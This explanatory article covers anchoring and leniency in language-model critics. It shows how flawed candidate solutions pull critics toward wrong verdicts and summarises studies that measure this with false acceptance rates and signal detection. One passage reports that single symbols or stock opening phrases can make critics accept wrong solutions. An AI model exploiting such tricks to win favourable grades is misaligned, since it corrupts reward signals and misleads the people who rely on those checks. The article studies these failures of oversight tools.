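# How a Flawed Solution Anchors the Language Model That Checks It

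## What it means for a critic to be anchored, and how it is measured

A language model is a computer system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text, including worked solutions to problems in mathematics, science and programming. It can also check such solutions. A model that does this is called a critic, though research papers also use the terms judge, verifier and grader. The critic receives a problem and a proposed solution, and has to judge the solution or find any errors in it.

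Critics check work that people have no time to check. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, describes the ordinary commercial case. A team cannot read every output of its product, so it lets a critic score them and keeps whichever prompts and models score well. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, add that critics also filter content and decide whether a piece of work needs another revision. A critic can also pick the best of several candidate solutions, or supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes highly scored outputs more likely. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use one critic for both jobs, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a critic of mathematical proofs that helps to train a writer of proofs. For some problems, a simple program can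 check the final answer instead. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a move toward critics in fields where no such program exists. In those fields, a critic does particular harm when it marks a wrong answer correct, because the training then rewards the mistake.

A critic can fail in two directions. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidate solutions that it calls correct, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct ones that it calls wrong. (Papers that count "correct" as the positive verdict call the false acceptance rate a false-positive rate. Papers that count the discovery of an error as positive use the same words for the opposite mistake.)

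### Anchoring in people and in critics

The term "anchoring" comes from psychology, where Tversky and Kahneman (1974) used it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* for the pull of a starting value on a later estimate. They spun a wheel of fortune to give subjects a number between 0 and 100, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower, and then asked for the percentage. Subjects who saw 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and those who saw 65 gave 45. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. A person's own unfinished calculation can also act as an anchor. High school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 for those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for those who saw the numbers in ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman thought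 that people start from the value they have and adjust it too little.

A critic is anchored when a solution or value it has been shown pulls its later judgement further than the content justifies. Some pull can be justified because a candidate solution, unlike a random number, is evidence. A model that cannot prove a theorem itself but accepts a sound proof after reading it has made no mistake. Kapetanovic and colleagues avoid this difficulty by attaching a randomly drawn earlier score to a fixed text. The score carries no information about the text, so any movement toward it is unjustified. Researchers cannot randomise the content of a worked solution in quite this way, so they need another baseline.

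The usual baseline is unaided solving, in which the model answers the problem without seeing a candidate solution. To test for anchoring, researchers compare this baseline with how the same model handles the same problem when it sees the candidate solution. If the model avoids an error when working alone but accepts it in the candidate solution, seeing that solution may have caused the mistake.

Comparing solving with judging is awkward because solving produces an answer and judging produces a verdict. One way to keep the task constant is to make the model solve both times. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a model a problem by itself, and then the same problem with one or two wrong drafts, which are earlier attempts included in the prompt. Another way is to have the model judge both times and change what comes before the judging. A solve-first critic must write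 its own answer before it judges the candidate solution. In the strictest form, blind solving, the critic answers before the candidate solution appears in its prompt. The critic then compares the candidate with its own answer, which serves as the reference solution. A person or a stronger model can also write the reference solution.

Most current critics write a chain of thought, the reasoning steps that precede an answer, and reasoning models are specially trained to write long ones. A critic could in principle solve the problem again there and ignore the solution it has read. The worry about anchoring is that the new calculation will be biased toward the old one, so a check that looks independent will partly copy the solution it is meant to test.

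Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's opinion in order to please. Anchoring is different because it can occur with an unsigned solution that nobody in the conversation defends.

### A counting example

In a hypothetical example, a model solves 90 of 100 problems on its own. A researcher then writes one wrong solution to each problem and asks the same model to check them, and it accepts 40. Since the model failed only 10 problems on its own, at least 30 of the wrong solutions it accepted were for problems it had solved. The number could be as high as 40, because the model may have rejected the wrong solutions to all 10 problems it failed.

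Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, turns this reasoning into a bound. Take a critic that works out its own final answer independently of the candidate solution and accepts only when the two answers match exactly. It can accept a wrong solution only by reaching the same wrong answer, and that cannot happen more often than it gets the problem wrong. Hence:

false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − solving accuracy

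In the example the bound is 0.10 and the measured rate is 0.40. Zhou treats the excess, here 0.30, as a measure of anchoring.

That interpretation depends heavily on the matching rule, which an ordinary critic may not follow. A critic that answers "correct" every time, without using the solution, has a false acceptance rate of 1.00. If it can solve 90 percent of the problems, its excess is 0.90, the largest possible for a model with that accuracy, even though no solution has influenced it. The excess therefore shows that the critic is doing something other than solving the problem and comparing answers, but doesn't establish whether the critic is anchored.

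### Other causes of the same gap

A critic that always answers "correct" is an extreme case of leniency, a tendency to say "correct" whatever the solution. To detect leniency, researchers have to show the critic right solutions as well as wrong ones and see how often it rejects the right ones.

Some false acceptances come from shared errors, which are mistakes the critic would also make when solving the problem unaided. For example, there are 41 whole numbers from 10 to 50, counting both ends, but subtraction gives 40. A model that makes this mistake in its own work will probably accept it in another's. If the model's 90 percent accuracy holds for the problems on which it judges wrong solutions, shared errors can explain at most 10 of the 40 acceptances in the counting example. Often it doesn't hold, because researchers tend to collect wrong solutions from other models, and models fail on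 hard problems. Suppose the 90 percent comes from a benchmark of 1,000 problems, and wrong solutions exist for only 100 of them, mostly the hardest. The critic might solve just 60 of those 100, and shared errors could then explain all 40 acceptances. Zhou therefore defines solving accuracy over the problems where the candidate solution is wrong.

Luck is another cause, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and can solve a problem on one attempt but fail on the next. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems. It will solve about 60 on a single attempt, but would fail on about 24 of those if it tried again. A critic that re-solves each problem without saying so could therefore accept an error on a problem it solved earlier, because its second attempt happens to reach the same wrong answer as the solution it is checking. At 90 percent accuracy,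 a second attempt would fail, on average, on at most nine of the 90 solved problems, so luck might account for some of the 30 acceptances but not for most of them. Repeated sampling helps with this problem. Cheng and colleagues sample 16 solutions per problem in each condition, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, take eight verdicts on each solution.

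The wrong solutions may also be unusually hard to catch. Researchers sometimes choose them for that reason, to make the test demanding. Teams can also select them unintentionally. Gozel points out that a team that keeps whatever its critic scores highly will end up keeping wrong outputs that satisfy the critic. A critic that would never drop a minus sign in its own derivation can still miss one dropped on the fourteenth line of an otherwise clean solution. It can miss the error without being pulled toward the solution's answer.

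Some selection is hard to avoid. Cheng and colleagues keep only problems on which strong models produced at least two right and two wrong responses, and use those models' wrong responses as drafts. This guards against absurd drafts and impossible problems, but it also limits any finding to plausible errors on problems of moderate difficulty.

### Telling right from wrong, and the threshold for saying "wrong"

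A critic's false acceptance rate depends on both how well it distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones and how much evidence of error it requires before it says "wrong". Poor discrimination and reluctance to report errors call for different remedies, so it helps to separate them, as psychologists do with signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) mentions factory inspectors, who often detect fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. This is usually because they have become more reluctant to call an item faulty, not because they have become worse at seeing faults.

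Applied to critics, the theory supposes that each solution produces some amount of evidence of error. Wrong solutions produce more of it on average, but the two distributions overlap. The critic says "wrong" whenever the evidence passes a threshold, known as the criterion. Let H be the share of wrong solutions that the critic rejects, which equals 1 minus the false acceptance rate, and let F be the share of right solutions that it rejects, which is the false rejection rate. Then:

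d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first measure, d' (read "d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two distributions. A d' of 0 means that the critic cannot tell right from wrong. The second, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those averages. With errors as the signal, a positive c means that the critic is biased against saying "wrong". Textbooks call such a threshold conservative, but Mazaheri and Mazaheri warn that the word can mislead here, because a critic that is cautious about alleging errors is lenient toward the solution.

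Three invented critics show how the measures work.

| Critic | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.10 | 2.93 | −0.18 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.004 | 2.91 | 1.20 |

For critic A, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.05) is −1.645. Their difference is 1.90, and the negative of half their sum is 0.70. Critic A accepts 40 of 100 wrong solutions, like the model in the counting example.

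Critic B's error rates are those the same model could reach by solving each problem and comparing answers. Its own answer is wrong on 10 problems in 100, so it rejects the right solution to those 10. On five of them, its wrong answer matches the wrong solution it is checking, so it accepts that solution. Critic A discriminates less well than B and is more lenient.

Critic C accepts as many wrong solutions as A, but it discriminates almost as well as B. Its false acceptances come from a very high threshold for rejecting a solution. Stricter instructions might therefore bring C close to B's performance. They could not do the same for A, because at a neutral threshold (c = 0) A would reject 83 percent of wrong solutions but also 17 percent of right ones. The rates of A and C differ only for right solutions, so a study that reports only false acceptances would make the two critics look identical.

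Neither d' nor c identifies anchoring by itself. If a wrong solution shifts the critic's calculation toward the wrong answer, the critic becomes worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and d' falls. But d' is also low when the critic cannot follow a long derivation. If seeing any finished solution, right or wrong, makes the critic more inclined to approve, c rises, and the verdicts look the same as those of a critic that was lenient to begin with. Signal detection narrows down what has changed. To find out whether the presented solution caused the change, researchers still have to vary what the critic sees while keeping the model and the problems fixed.

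According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d' is independent of the threshold only if both distributions are normal and equally wide, which graded ratings can test but yes-or-no verdicts cannot. Rates of 0 or 1 also make z infinite. The most common fix is to replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of solutions of that kind. A critic that rejects none of 50 right solutions thus gets an F of 0.01, and one that rejects none of 500 gets 0.001. This difference alone raises d' by about 0.76, so values near the ceiling depend partly on how many solutions were tested.

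Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that the criterion c, when computed from right-or-wrong labels, depends on the benchmark's mix of examples, so a value from one set of solutions does not transfer to another. It also reflects any preference the model has for one answer word. A model that favours "yes" looks lenient when asked "Is this solution correct?" and severe when asked "Does this solution contain an error?" Dong and colleagues ask their questions about tool use in both directions to separate word preference from leniency, and the same check works for a critic.

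## Comparing how a model solves a problem with how it judges one

The most direct way to look for anchoring is to have a model solve a problem and then, separately, judge someone else's solution to it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains the earliest well-known case of the two disagreeing. To find out whether critics could replace human raters of chatbots, the researchers showed a critic a question with answers from two chatbots and asked which was better. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with human experts on 85 percent of the comparisons in which neither declared a tie, while the experts agreed with each other on 81 percent.

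GPT-4 was much worse at judging mathematics, partly because a model that cannot solve a problem will struggle to grade it. But Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 misjudged answers to elementary problems that it could solve.

In one problem, Benjamin buys 5 science fiction novels at $20 each, 3 history books at $30 each and 2 philosophy books at $45 each. The total is 100 + 90 + 90 = $280, and GPT-4 gave that answer when it solved the problem without seeing other answers. When it was given two wrong answers to critique, $115 and $295, it judged $295 correct and wrote the calculation as 100 + 90 + 90 = 295.

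GPT-4 calculated all three products correctly. Only its total was wrong, and it matched the chatbot's $295. An ordinary addition error could just as easily have produced 270 or 290, so GPT-4 probably took the total from the chatbot's answer. How this happened is less clear, because GPT-4 called that answer correct before doing the arithmetic. A language model's next word depends on all the preceding text, including its own, so that verdict may have influenced the total as much as the chatbot's answer did.

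Another example is a logic question about whether bananas cost more than both apples and oranges, given that oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas. GPT-4 correctly concluded that they do when it solved the problem on its own. But when it judged the two chatbots, which had both answered "false", it called both answers accurate. Zheng and colleagues mention a similar weakness in GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 but give no counts.

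### Ten questions and three prompts

Zheng and colleagues measured the problem with 10 mathematics questions, each answered by two small open models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, because critics often favour whichever answer comes first. That made 20 judgements for each of three prompts. A judgement counted as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

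| Prompt | How GPT-4 had to begin | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Default | By comparing the two answers | 14 of 20 |
| Solve-first | By solving the problem itself, with both answers already in view | 6 of 20 |
| Reference | By comparing both answers with its own, which it had written in a separate call | 3 of 20 |

GPT-4 can copy a mistake from an answer it is judging even when the prompt tells it to solve the problem independently first. One question asks how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The inequality means that x lies between −15 and 5, so the 19 integers from −14 to 4 satisfy it. One chatbot answered 19 without showing any working. The other found the right range but miscounted the integers in it as 20. Under the solve-first prompt, GPT-4 repeated the second chatbot's derivation almost word for word, including the miscount, and so marked 20 correct and 19 wrong. Working alone, GPT-4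 had used a different method and got the right answer. It split the range at −5, counted 10 integers on one side and 9 on the other, and added them to get 19.

The transcripts are better evidence than the counts. With only twenty judgements of ten questions, the fall from 6 failures to 3 could easily be chance. Each question was judged twice, with the answers in both orders, so a total of 3 means that on at least one question GPT-4 failed in one order but not the other. The fall from 14 to 6 is less likely to be chance, but the prompts differed in more than the instruction to solve the problem. In the default prompt, Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. In the other two, they asked only for correctness and helpfulness. Some of the improvement may have come from telling GPT-4 that correctness mattered.

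There is also no count of right answers that GPT-4 called wrong, so the failures may have fallen only because the later prompts made it stricter. The 14 failures are not broken down by whether GPT-4 could solve the question, so shared errors may account for some of them. The sample judgements came from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which today's models far surpass.

### Sorting verdicts by who was right

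Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, *Do Before You Judge*, whose data allow the sorting that Zheng and colleagues did not do. They tested 11 critics from the Llama, Mistral, Gemini and Gemma families on 21 tasks. Fourteen tasks were subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Three were sets of arithmetic word problems, GSM8K and two variants. In the other four, a model picked the better of two chatbot replies, and its pick was scored against human preference.

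Each task had 100 questions. Three other models, Ministral 8B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, answered all of them, and the critic judged one answer at a time as correct or incorrect. Each critic also answered the questions on its own. For the academic and arithmetic questions, the judging prompt told the critic to solve the problem first, with the candidate solution in view. Those results should therefore be compared with GPT-4's 6 failures in 20 rather than its 14 in 20.

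Llama 3.1 405B scored 89 out of 100 for its verdicts on the MMLU-Pro questions it had solved and 33 on those it had failed. This gap may not reflect what the model knows, because the questions a critic can solve are mostly easy ones that the answering model also tends to get right, and a critic inclined to say "correct" will do well on them regardless of its knowledge. Lin and colleagues therefore divided the questions by whether the answering model was right, and found that the critics did well when the answer was right, even on questions they had failed themselves, and much worse when it was wrong.

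Anchoring would show up on questions that the critic solved on its own but the answering model got wrong. On those questions in MMLU-Pro, the critics scored between 0.46 and 0.75 out of 1, with Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 at about 0.60. When the task was to choose between two pieces of chatbot writing, the best critic scored only 0.44.

It is not obvious what these scores measure. Lin and colleagues define their score as F1, which combines two shares:

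precision = the share of "correct" verdicts that fall on right answers

recall = the share of right answers that receive a "correct" verdict

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a set that contains only wrong answers, every "correct" verdict is mistaken, so precision is zero, or undefined if the critic gives no such verdicts. Recall is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Under this definition, the score cannot be 0.46 or 0.75.

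A caption in the paper calls the same figures "accuracy", which would mean that the critics accepted between 25 and 54 percent of the wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions they had solved. The other plausible reading is that the figures are F1 scores that count "incorrect" as the verdict to detect. Precision is then 1, so a critic scoring 0.46 caught 30 percent of the wrong answers and one scoring 0.75 caught 60 percent. The critics would then have accepted between 40 and 70 percent of the wrong answers. Under either reading, they accepted a large share of wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly on their own.

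Some of those acceptances may not be due to anchoring. A model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question, especially when it has only two pieces of writing to choose between, so a critic did not really understand some of the questions it "solved". However, Lin and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all the randomness in a model's choice of words, so luck in sampling explains little here.

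Leniency is a bigger rival explanation. Lin and colleagues subtracted the percentage of answers that were right from the percentage that each critic called right. On MMLU-Pro, every critic called too many answers right, with an excess ranging from 11 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 22 for Mistral Large 2. The excess was 23 to 36 points on the writing comparisons and 1 to 7 on GSM8K. Rejecting right answers lowers the excess, so Mistral Large 2 must have accepted wrong answers in at least 22 percent of all its MMLU-Pro judgements.

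The small excess on GSM8K is little reassurance, because the answering models made few mistakes on those problems. Even a critic that called every answer correct would have a small excess there, equal to the share of wrong answers. The excess also doesn't distinguish leniency from anchoring, since either would produce it.

### Does solving a problem help a critic judge it?

Lin and colleagues also asked whether a critic judges a question better because it can solve that question. A plain correlation would mislead, for the reason already given: easy questions produce right answers, and right answers suit a lenient critic. They used a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things move together after removing the part that a third thing explains. For each question, let G record whether the critic solved it alone, J whether its verdict was right, and A whether the answering model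 was right. Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If r stands for the ordinary correlation between two of them, the partial correlation of G and J given A is:

[r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²) × (1 − r(J,A)²)]

A hypothetical example with 1,000 problems illustrates the formula. One critic ignores the solutions and says "correct" at random 90 percent of the time. The other accepts a solution only if its answer matches the critic's own. Both critics solve the same problems when working alone. On problems that neither the critics nor the answering model can solve, a critic's wrong answer matches the model's one time in five.

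| Who solved the problem alone | Problems | Right verdicts, random critic | Right verdicts, comparing critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 450 | 405 | 450 |
| Only the answering model | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| Only the critic | 250 | 25 | 250 |
| Neither | 250 | 25 | 200 |

The random critic uses none of its knowledge, yet the plain correlation between its solving and judging is 0.35. This is because its verdicts are right mostly when the answer being checked is right, and it solves more of those problems. With r(G,A) at 0.44 and r(J,A) at 0.80, the formula gives a partial correlation of 0. For the comparing critic, the plain correlation is 0.51 and the partial correlation is 0.57. Both are well below 1 because this critic can reject a wrong solution when its own answer is a different wrong one.

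In the real data, Lin and colleagues report 33 partial correlations in detail, for 11 critics on three sets of questions. Of these, 25 were below 0.3, and none reached 0.5. On MMLU-Pro they ranged from 0.13 to 0.29. When the critics received their own separately written answers as reference solutions, those values rose to between 0.41 and 0.59, about the same as the comparing critic's value in the example. So the critics had knowledge that they mostly failed to use when the prompt contained only someone else's solution.

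Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the ability to judge is largely independent of the ability to solve seems too strong. Their own results show that models which solve more problems also tend to judge better overall, and *Variation in Verification* (2026), a study of 14 open models and GPT-4o, found that the two abilities were generally correlated, to a degree that varied with the difficulty of the problems. A low partial correlation also doesn't always mean that the abilities are independent. Mistral Medium 3, for example, solved every problem in one of the arithmetic sets, so its correlation there is undefined, though Lin and colleagues list it as 0. The low values establish only that knowing a critic solved a particular question tells you surprisingly little about whether it will judge an answer to that question correctly.

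### When judging is less accurate than solving

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, found that models were often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks, although people often assume that checking is easier. The study tested several families of models on multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. The models were more reliable at accepting right solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small, local errors in solutions that were nearly right.

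Models often score lower at judging solutions than at solving problems, which is more striking because guessing helps more with judging. A model that guesses at random will pick the right answer from ten options 10 percent of the time, but will give the right verdict on a solution about half the time.

The size of the gap, however, depends on the mix of right and wrong solutions the critic sees. Critic A from the previous section solves 90 percent of problems, accepts 40 percent of wrong solutions and rejects 5 percent of right ones. If half the solutions are wrong, its verdicts are right 77.5 percent of the time, well below its solving accuracy. If only one in ten is wrong, its verdicts are right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly above it. A claim that a model judges worse than it solves is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the solutions were wrong.

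This kind of gap can have causes other than anchoring. For example, a critic may not read a nearly perfect solution carefully enough. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that critics were more accurate when given explicit criteria for judging, which suggests that part of the gap came from an unclear task.

*Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) offers evidence for shallow reading. Two models answered questions about a passage and then judged their own answers. The passage contained all the necessary information, so differences in background knowledge could not affect the result. On three of four benchmarks, the models answered more accurately than they judged. Bandyopadhyay then examined attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text as it writes. While judging, the models attended to the passage three to five times less than while answering, and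 they hardly attended to the answer they were judging.

That does not fit a simple account of anchoring, in which the critic reads the candidate closely and is drawn toward it. These critics seem to have approved answers without reading them closely. But attention is only a rough guide to influence, because a short answer can affect a verdict without receiving much attention. The design also cannot show the effect at issue here, because when a model judges its own work, every wrong answer it sees is one it produced when solving. All its false acceptances are then shared errors, or at least errors it has already made once.

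### Solving a problem, then correcting someone else's solution

In all these comparisons, the model switches from solving to judging and also sees a solution in its prompt, so either change could cause a wrong verdict. GPT-4's transcripts resolve this ambiguity because they include the number it copied, but a table of verdicts doesn't include that evidence.

In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) had each model return a complete solution both when working alone and when acting as critic. The critic reads another model's solution and must keep it if it is right and correct it if it isn't. A program can then grade the final answers from both roles in the same way. The researchers formed 48 pairs from 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and each model in a pair took a turn as critic of the other. The questions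 covered mathematics, general knowledge, programming and reasoning, and each model gave one fixed answer per question.

After reading another model's wrong solution, critics often failed questions they had solved alone. They gave the right answer to these questions only 40 percent of the time when the critic was the stronger model of the pair, and 17 percent when it was the weaker. When they got such a question wrong, stronger critics gave the other model's wrong answer 53 percent of the time, and weaker critics did so 65 percent of the time. In programming, a critic working alone never wrote exactly the same program as its partner, but after reading the partner's solution, its final program was identical to the partner's on 21 percent of the questions.

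One case closely resembles GPT-4's bookstore example. The question asks how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of primes, and 31² is 961 while 37² is over 1,000, so there is one for each of the 11 primes up to 31. Llama-3.1-8B stopped its list at 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B, the stronger model, answered 11 on its own. When it critiqued Llama's solution, it correctly wrote that the primes must be less than or equal to 31, but then gave the same list ending at 29 and answered 10. As with the $295, the critic used the right method but carried over one error from the other solution.

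Zhang and Shrestha tested whether the act of reviewing, rather than the other model's solution, makes critics drop right answers. They showed critics their own earlier solutions under the same prompt. In mathematics, critics kept 467 of the 468 right answers that the other model had missed, compared with 306 when they reviewed the other model's solutions. In general knowledge, they kept 449 of 493, compared with 218. So neither the prompt nor the second attempt explains much of the loss. The control is imperfect because it replaces a wrong solution with a right one, and seeing a right solution may make critics more likely to keep their answer. A second attempt beside an irrelevant text would have shown more clearly how many answers change without the influence of any solution. But how often critics gave the other model's particular wrong answer is hard to explain unless its solution influenced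 them.

A weak critic may gain by adopting a strong model's answers, but stronger critics did worse after reviewing a weaker model's solution. On questions that only one model of a pair got right when working alone, the stronger model was right about 70 percent of the time, averaged over the four subjects. After reviewing the weaker model's solution, it was right on about 55 percent of those same questions. Zhang and Shrestha had told the critics to keep a correct solution, which might favour the original, but had also warned them that the solution could be wrong.

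The models in these results answered without a long chain of thought. Zhang and Shrestha also tested Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems with its long reasoning mode turned on. When it reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's solutions, it kept 93 percent of the right answers that only it had found, up from 77 percent. It lost 18, and only 3 of those became Llama's answer. It did worse when it reviewed solutions from Qwen3-32B, a larger model from its own family. It lost 21 of the 64 right answers that only it had found, and 14 of those became the larger model's wrong answer. Some of the 14 may be shared errors rather than copied ones, because related models tend to make similar mistakes and Qwen3-8B's answers now varied from one attempt to the next.

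In a final test, three Qwen3 models reviewed one another's solutions with long reasoning turned on for both the solver and the critic. Each model solved 96 to 98 percent of the problems alone, so there were few disagreements. The critics ended with the right answer in 47 of the 48 cases where only the solver had been right, but in 24 of the 48 where only the critic had been right.

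## Comparing many solvers and critics: general leniency and shared errors

Leniency and shared errors are the main alternatives to anchoring as explanations for false acceptance. Researchers can test both by having many critics judge many solvers' answers to the same problems. A lenient critic accepts more errors than other critics, whoever wrote them. If all the critics often miss one solver's errors, those errors are hard to catch. If a critic accepts unusually many errors from one solver, the two probably have something in common.

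### How much of the problem is leniency?

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty critics in reinforcement learning, cites a language model that accepted 33.6 percent of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Those rates give a d' of 1.41 and a c of 0.28, so the critic was lenient and also had trouble telling right from wrong. With a neutral threshold and the same d', it would still accept 24 percent of wrong solutions, so leniency accounts for about 10 of the 34 percentage points.

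Some critics tend to be too strict rather than too lenient. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained specifically to score mathematics, accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2 percent of right ones, which gives a c of −0.89. Its test used artificially corrupted solutions, whose errors may be easier to catch than natural ones.

Critics can also accept an answer for reasons unrelated to its content. According to *Checking the Checkers*, single symbols and stock phrases that open a chain of reasoning can raise the average false acceptance rate to 80.6 percent for Llama-3-70B and 14.6 percent for GPT-4o. A single symbol contains no calculation that could distort the critic's own.

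### How a shared error gets accepted

The critic in Zhou's bound, which solves each problem independently and accepts only a matching answer, cannot be anchored. The only errors it accepts are shared ones, and its exact false acceptance rate is:

false acceptance rate = e × m

Here e is the share of wrongly solved problems that the critic also gets wrong, and m is how often the two wrong answers match when both are wrong.

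Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured m for hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. Among another 349 models, answering mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. So if a critic also gets wrong 40 percent of the four-option questions that a solver got wrong, it will accept about 24 percent of the solver's wrong answers even without anchoring.

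More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies. As models improve, e falls but m tends to rise, so shared errors decline more slowly than the models' accuracy would suggest. Kim and colleagues also used each model's stored answers as an answer key to grade other models. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. Grading consisted only of comparing answers, so favouritism does not explain this pattern.

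Shared errors also limit how much a team gains by adding critics. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten critics. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), the ten are worth about 3.5 independent critics. These errors are wrong verdicts, so some of the correlation may come from shared leniency.

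### Critics and solvers that resemble each other

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The nine problem sets covered school and competition mathematics, science, general knowledge and common sense, along with Sudoku, matrix multiplication and logic puzzles. Models judged their own solutions, those of other models in the same family and those of models from other families, writing out their reasoning before each verdict.

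The researchers wanted to know how much a critic helps when a solver keeps trying until the critic accepts a solution. With enough attempts, the share of accepted solutions that are right approaches the critic's precision. They therefore defined verifier gain as:

gain = precision − a

precision = a × r / [a × r + (1 − a) × w]

In these formulas, a is the solver's accuracy, r is the share of right solutions that the critic accepts, and w is its false acceptance rate. For example, if a solver is right 70 percent of the time and its critic accepts 95 percent of right solutions and 40 percent of wrong ones, precision is 85 percent and the gain is 15 percentage points. The gain is zero for a critic that accepts everything, and also for a model that checks its own work by solving the problem again and makes the same mistakes every time.

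Models gained least from judging their own solutions and most from judging those of other families. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. One reason may be that strong models already check their work while solving. An error that survives this check is likely to survive another by the same model. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

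To measure how closely a critic's solutions resembled a solver's, the researchers converted each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They compared 24 pairs of models from the same family and 108 from different families. The more alike the solutions were, the more of the solver's errors the critic accepted. The relationship had the same direction when they measured resemblance by the probability the critic assigned to the solver's text.

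Lu and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward solutions that resemble the critic's own. But similar solutions often contain the same mistakes, and the comparison does not separate the problems a critic could solve from those it couldn't, so shared errors could produce the whole pattern. The predictability of the text could also contribute. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that critics favoured text that was predictable to them, whether or not they had written it.

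### Six models judge one another's wrong answers

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on five datasets of questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or which side a finding is on. When each model judged its own answers, it accepted 71.0 percent of the wrong ones on average.

To find out whether the models were just lenient, the researchers had each of the six judge every wrong answer the group had produced, without saying which model had written it. This produced 122,364 judgements of 20,394 wrong answers. All six models were more likely to accept their own errors.

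| Critic | Adjusted odds ratio for its own errors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37 to 9.87 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68 to 6.19 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63 to 5.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81 to 3.58 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11 to 2.67 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06 to 2.62 |

The odds of acceptance are the share of answers accepted divided by the share rejected. Suppose a critic would accept another model's wrong answer to a question 60 percent of the time, which is odds of 1.5. With an odds ratio of 2.32, the critic would accept its own wrong answer 78 percent of the time, and with an odds ratio of 8.53, 93 percent of the time.

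The adjustment comes from a regression that accounts for how lenient each critic is and how readily critics accept each solver's errors. It also accounts for differences between datasets and questions, and for a critic being unusually accepting on a particular question. After these adjustments, the odds ratio compares the odds that a critic accepts an error when it is the same model as the solver with the odds when it is a different model. A critic that labels nearly everything "correct" would have an odds ratio near 1.

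The adjustment does not remove shared errors, because a model's own wrong answer is a mistake it makes unaided. To test whether those mistakes persisted, Jin and colleagues had the models answer again without seeing their earlier answers. The models got only 8.3 percent of 1,503 previously missed questions right. In 76 percent of cases they repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it.

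Zhou's bound for these questions is therefore about 92 percent, well above the measured 71 percent, so anchoring isn't needed to explain why these models accept their own errors. When the researchers had the models judge by re-solving the questions without seeing the answer, the average false acceptance rate rose to between 83 and 95 percent on the five datasets, compared with 68 to 76 percent for critics that saw the answer. The rate rose because the models mostly reached the same wrong answer again.

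These were mostly failures to interpret an image, and the critics saw short answers without worked solutions. The results may not carry over to a long derivation, where a critic can look for a faulty step.

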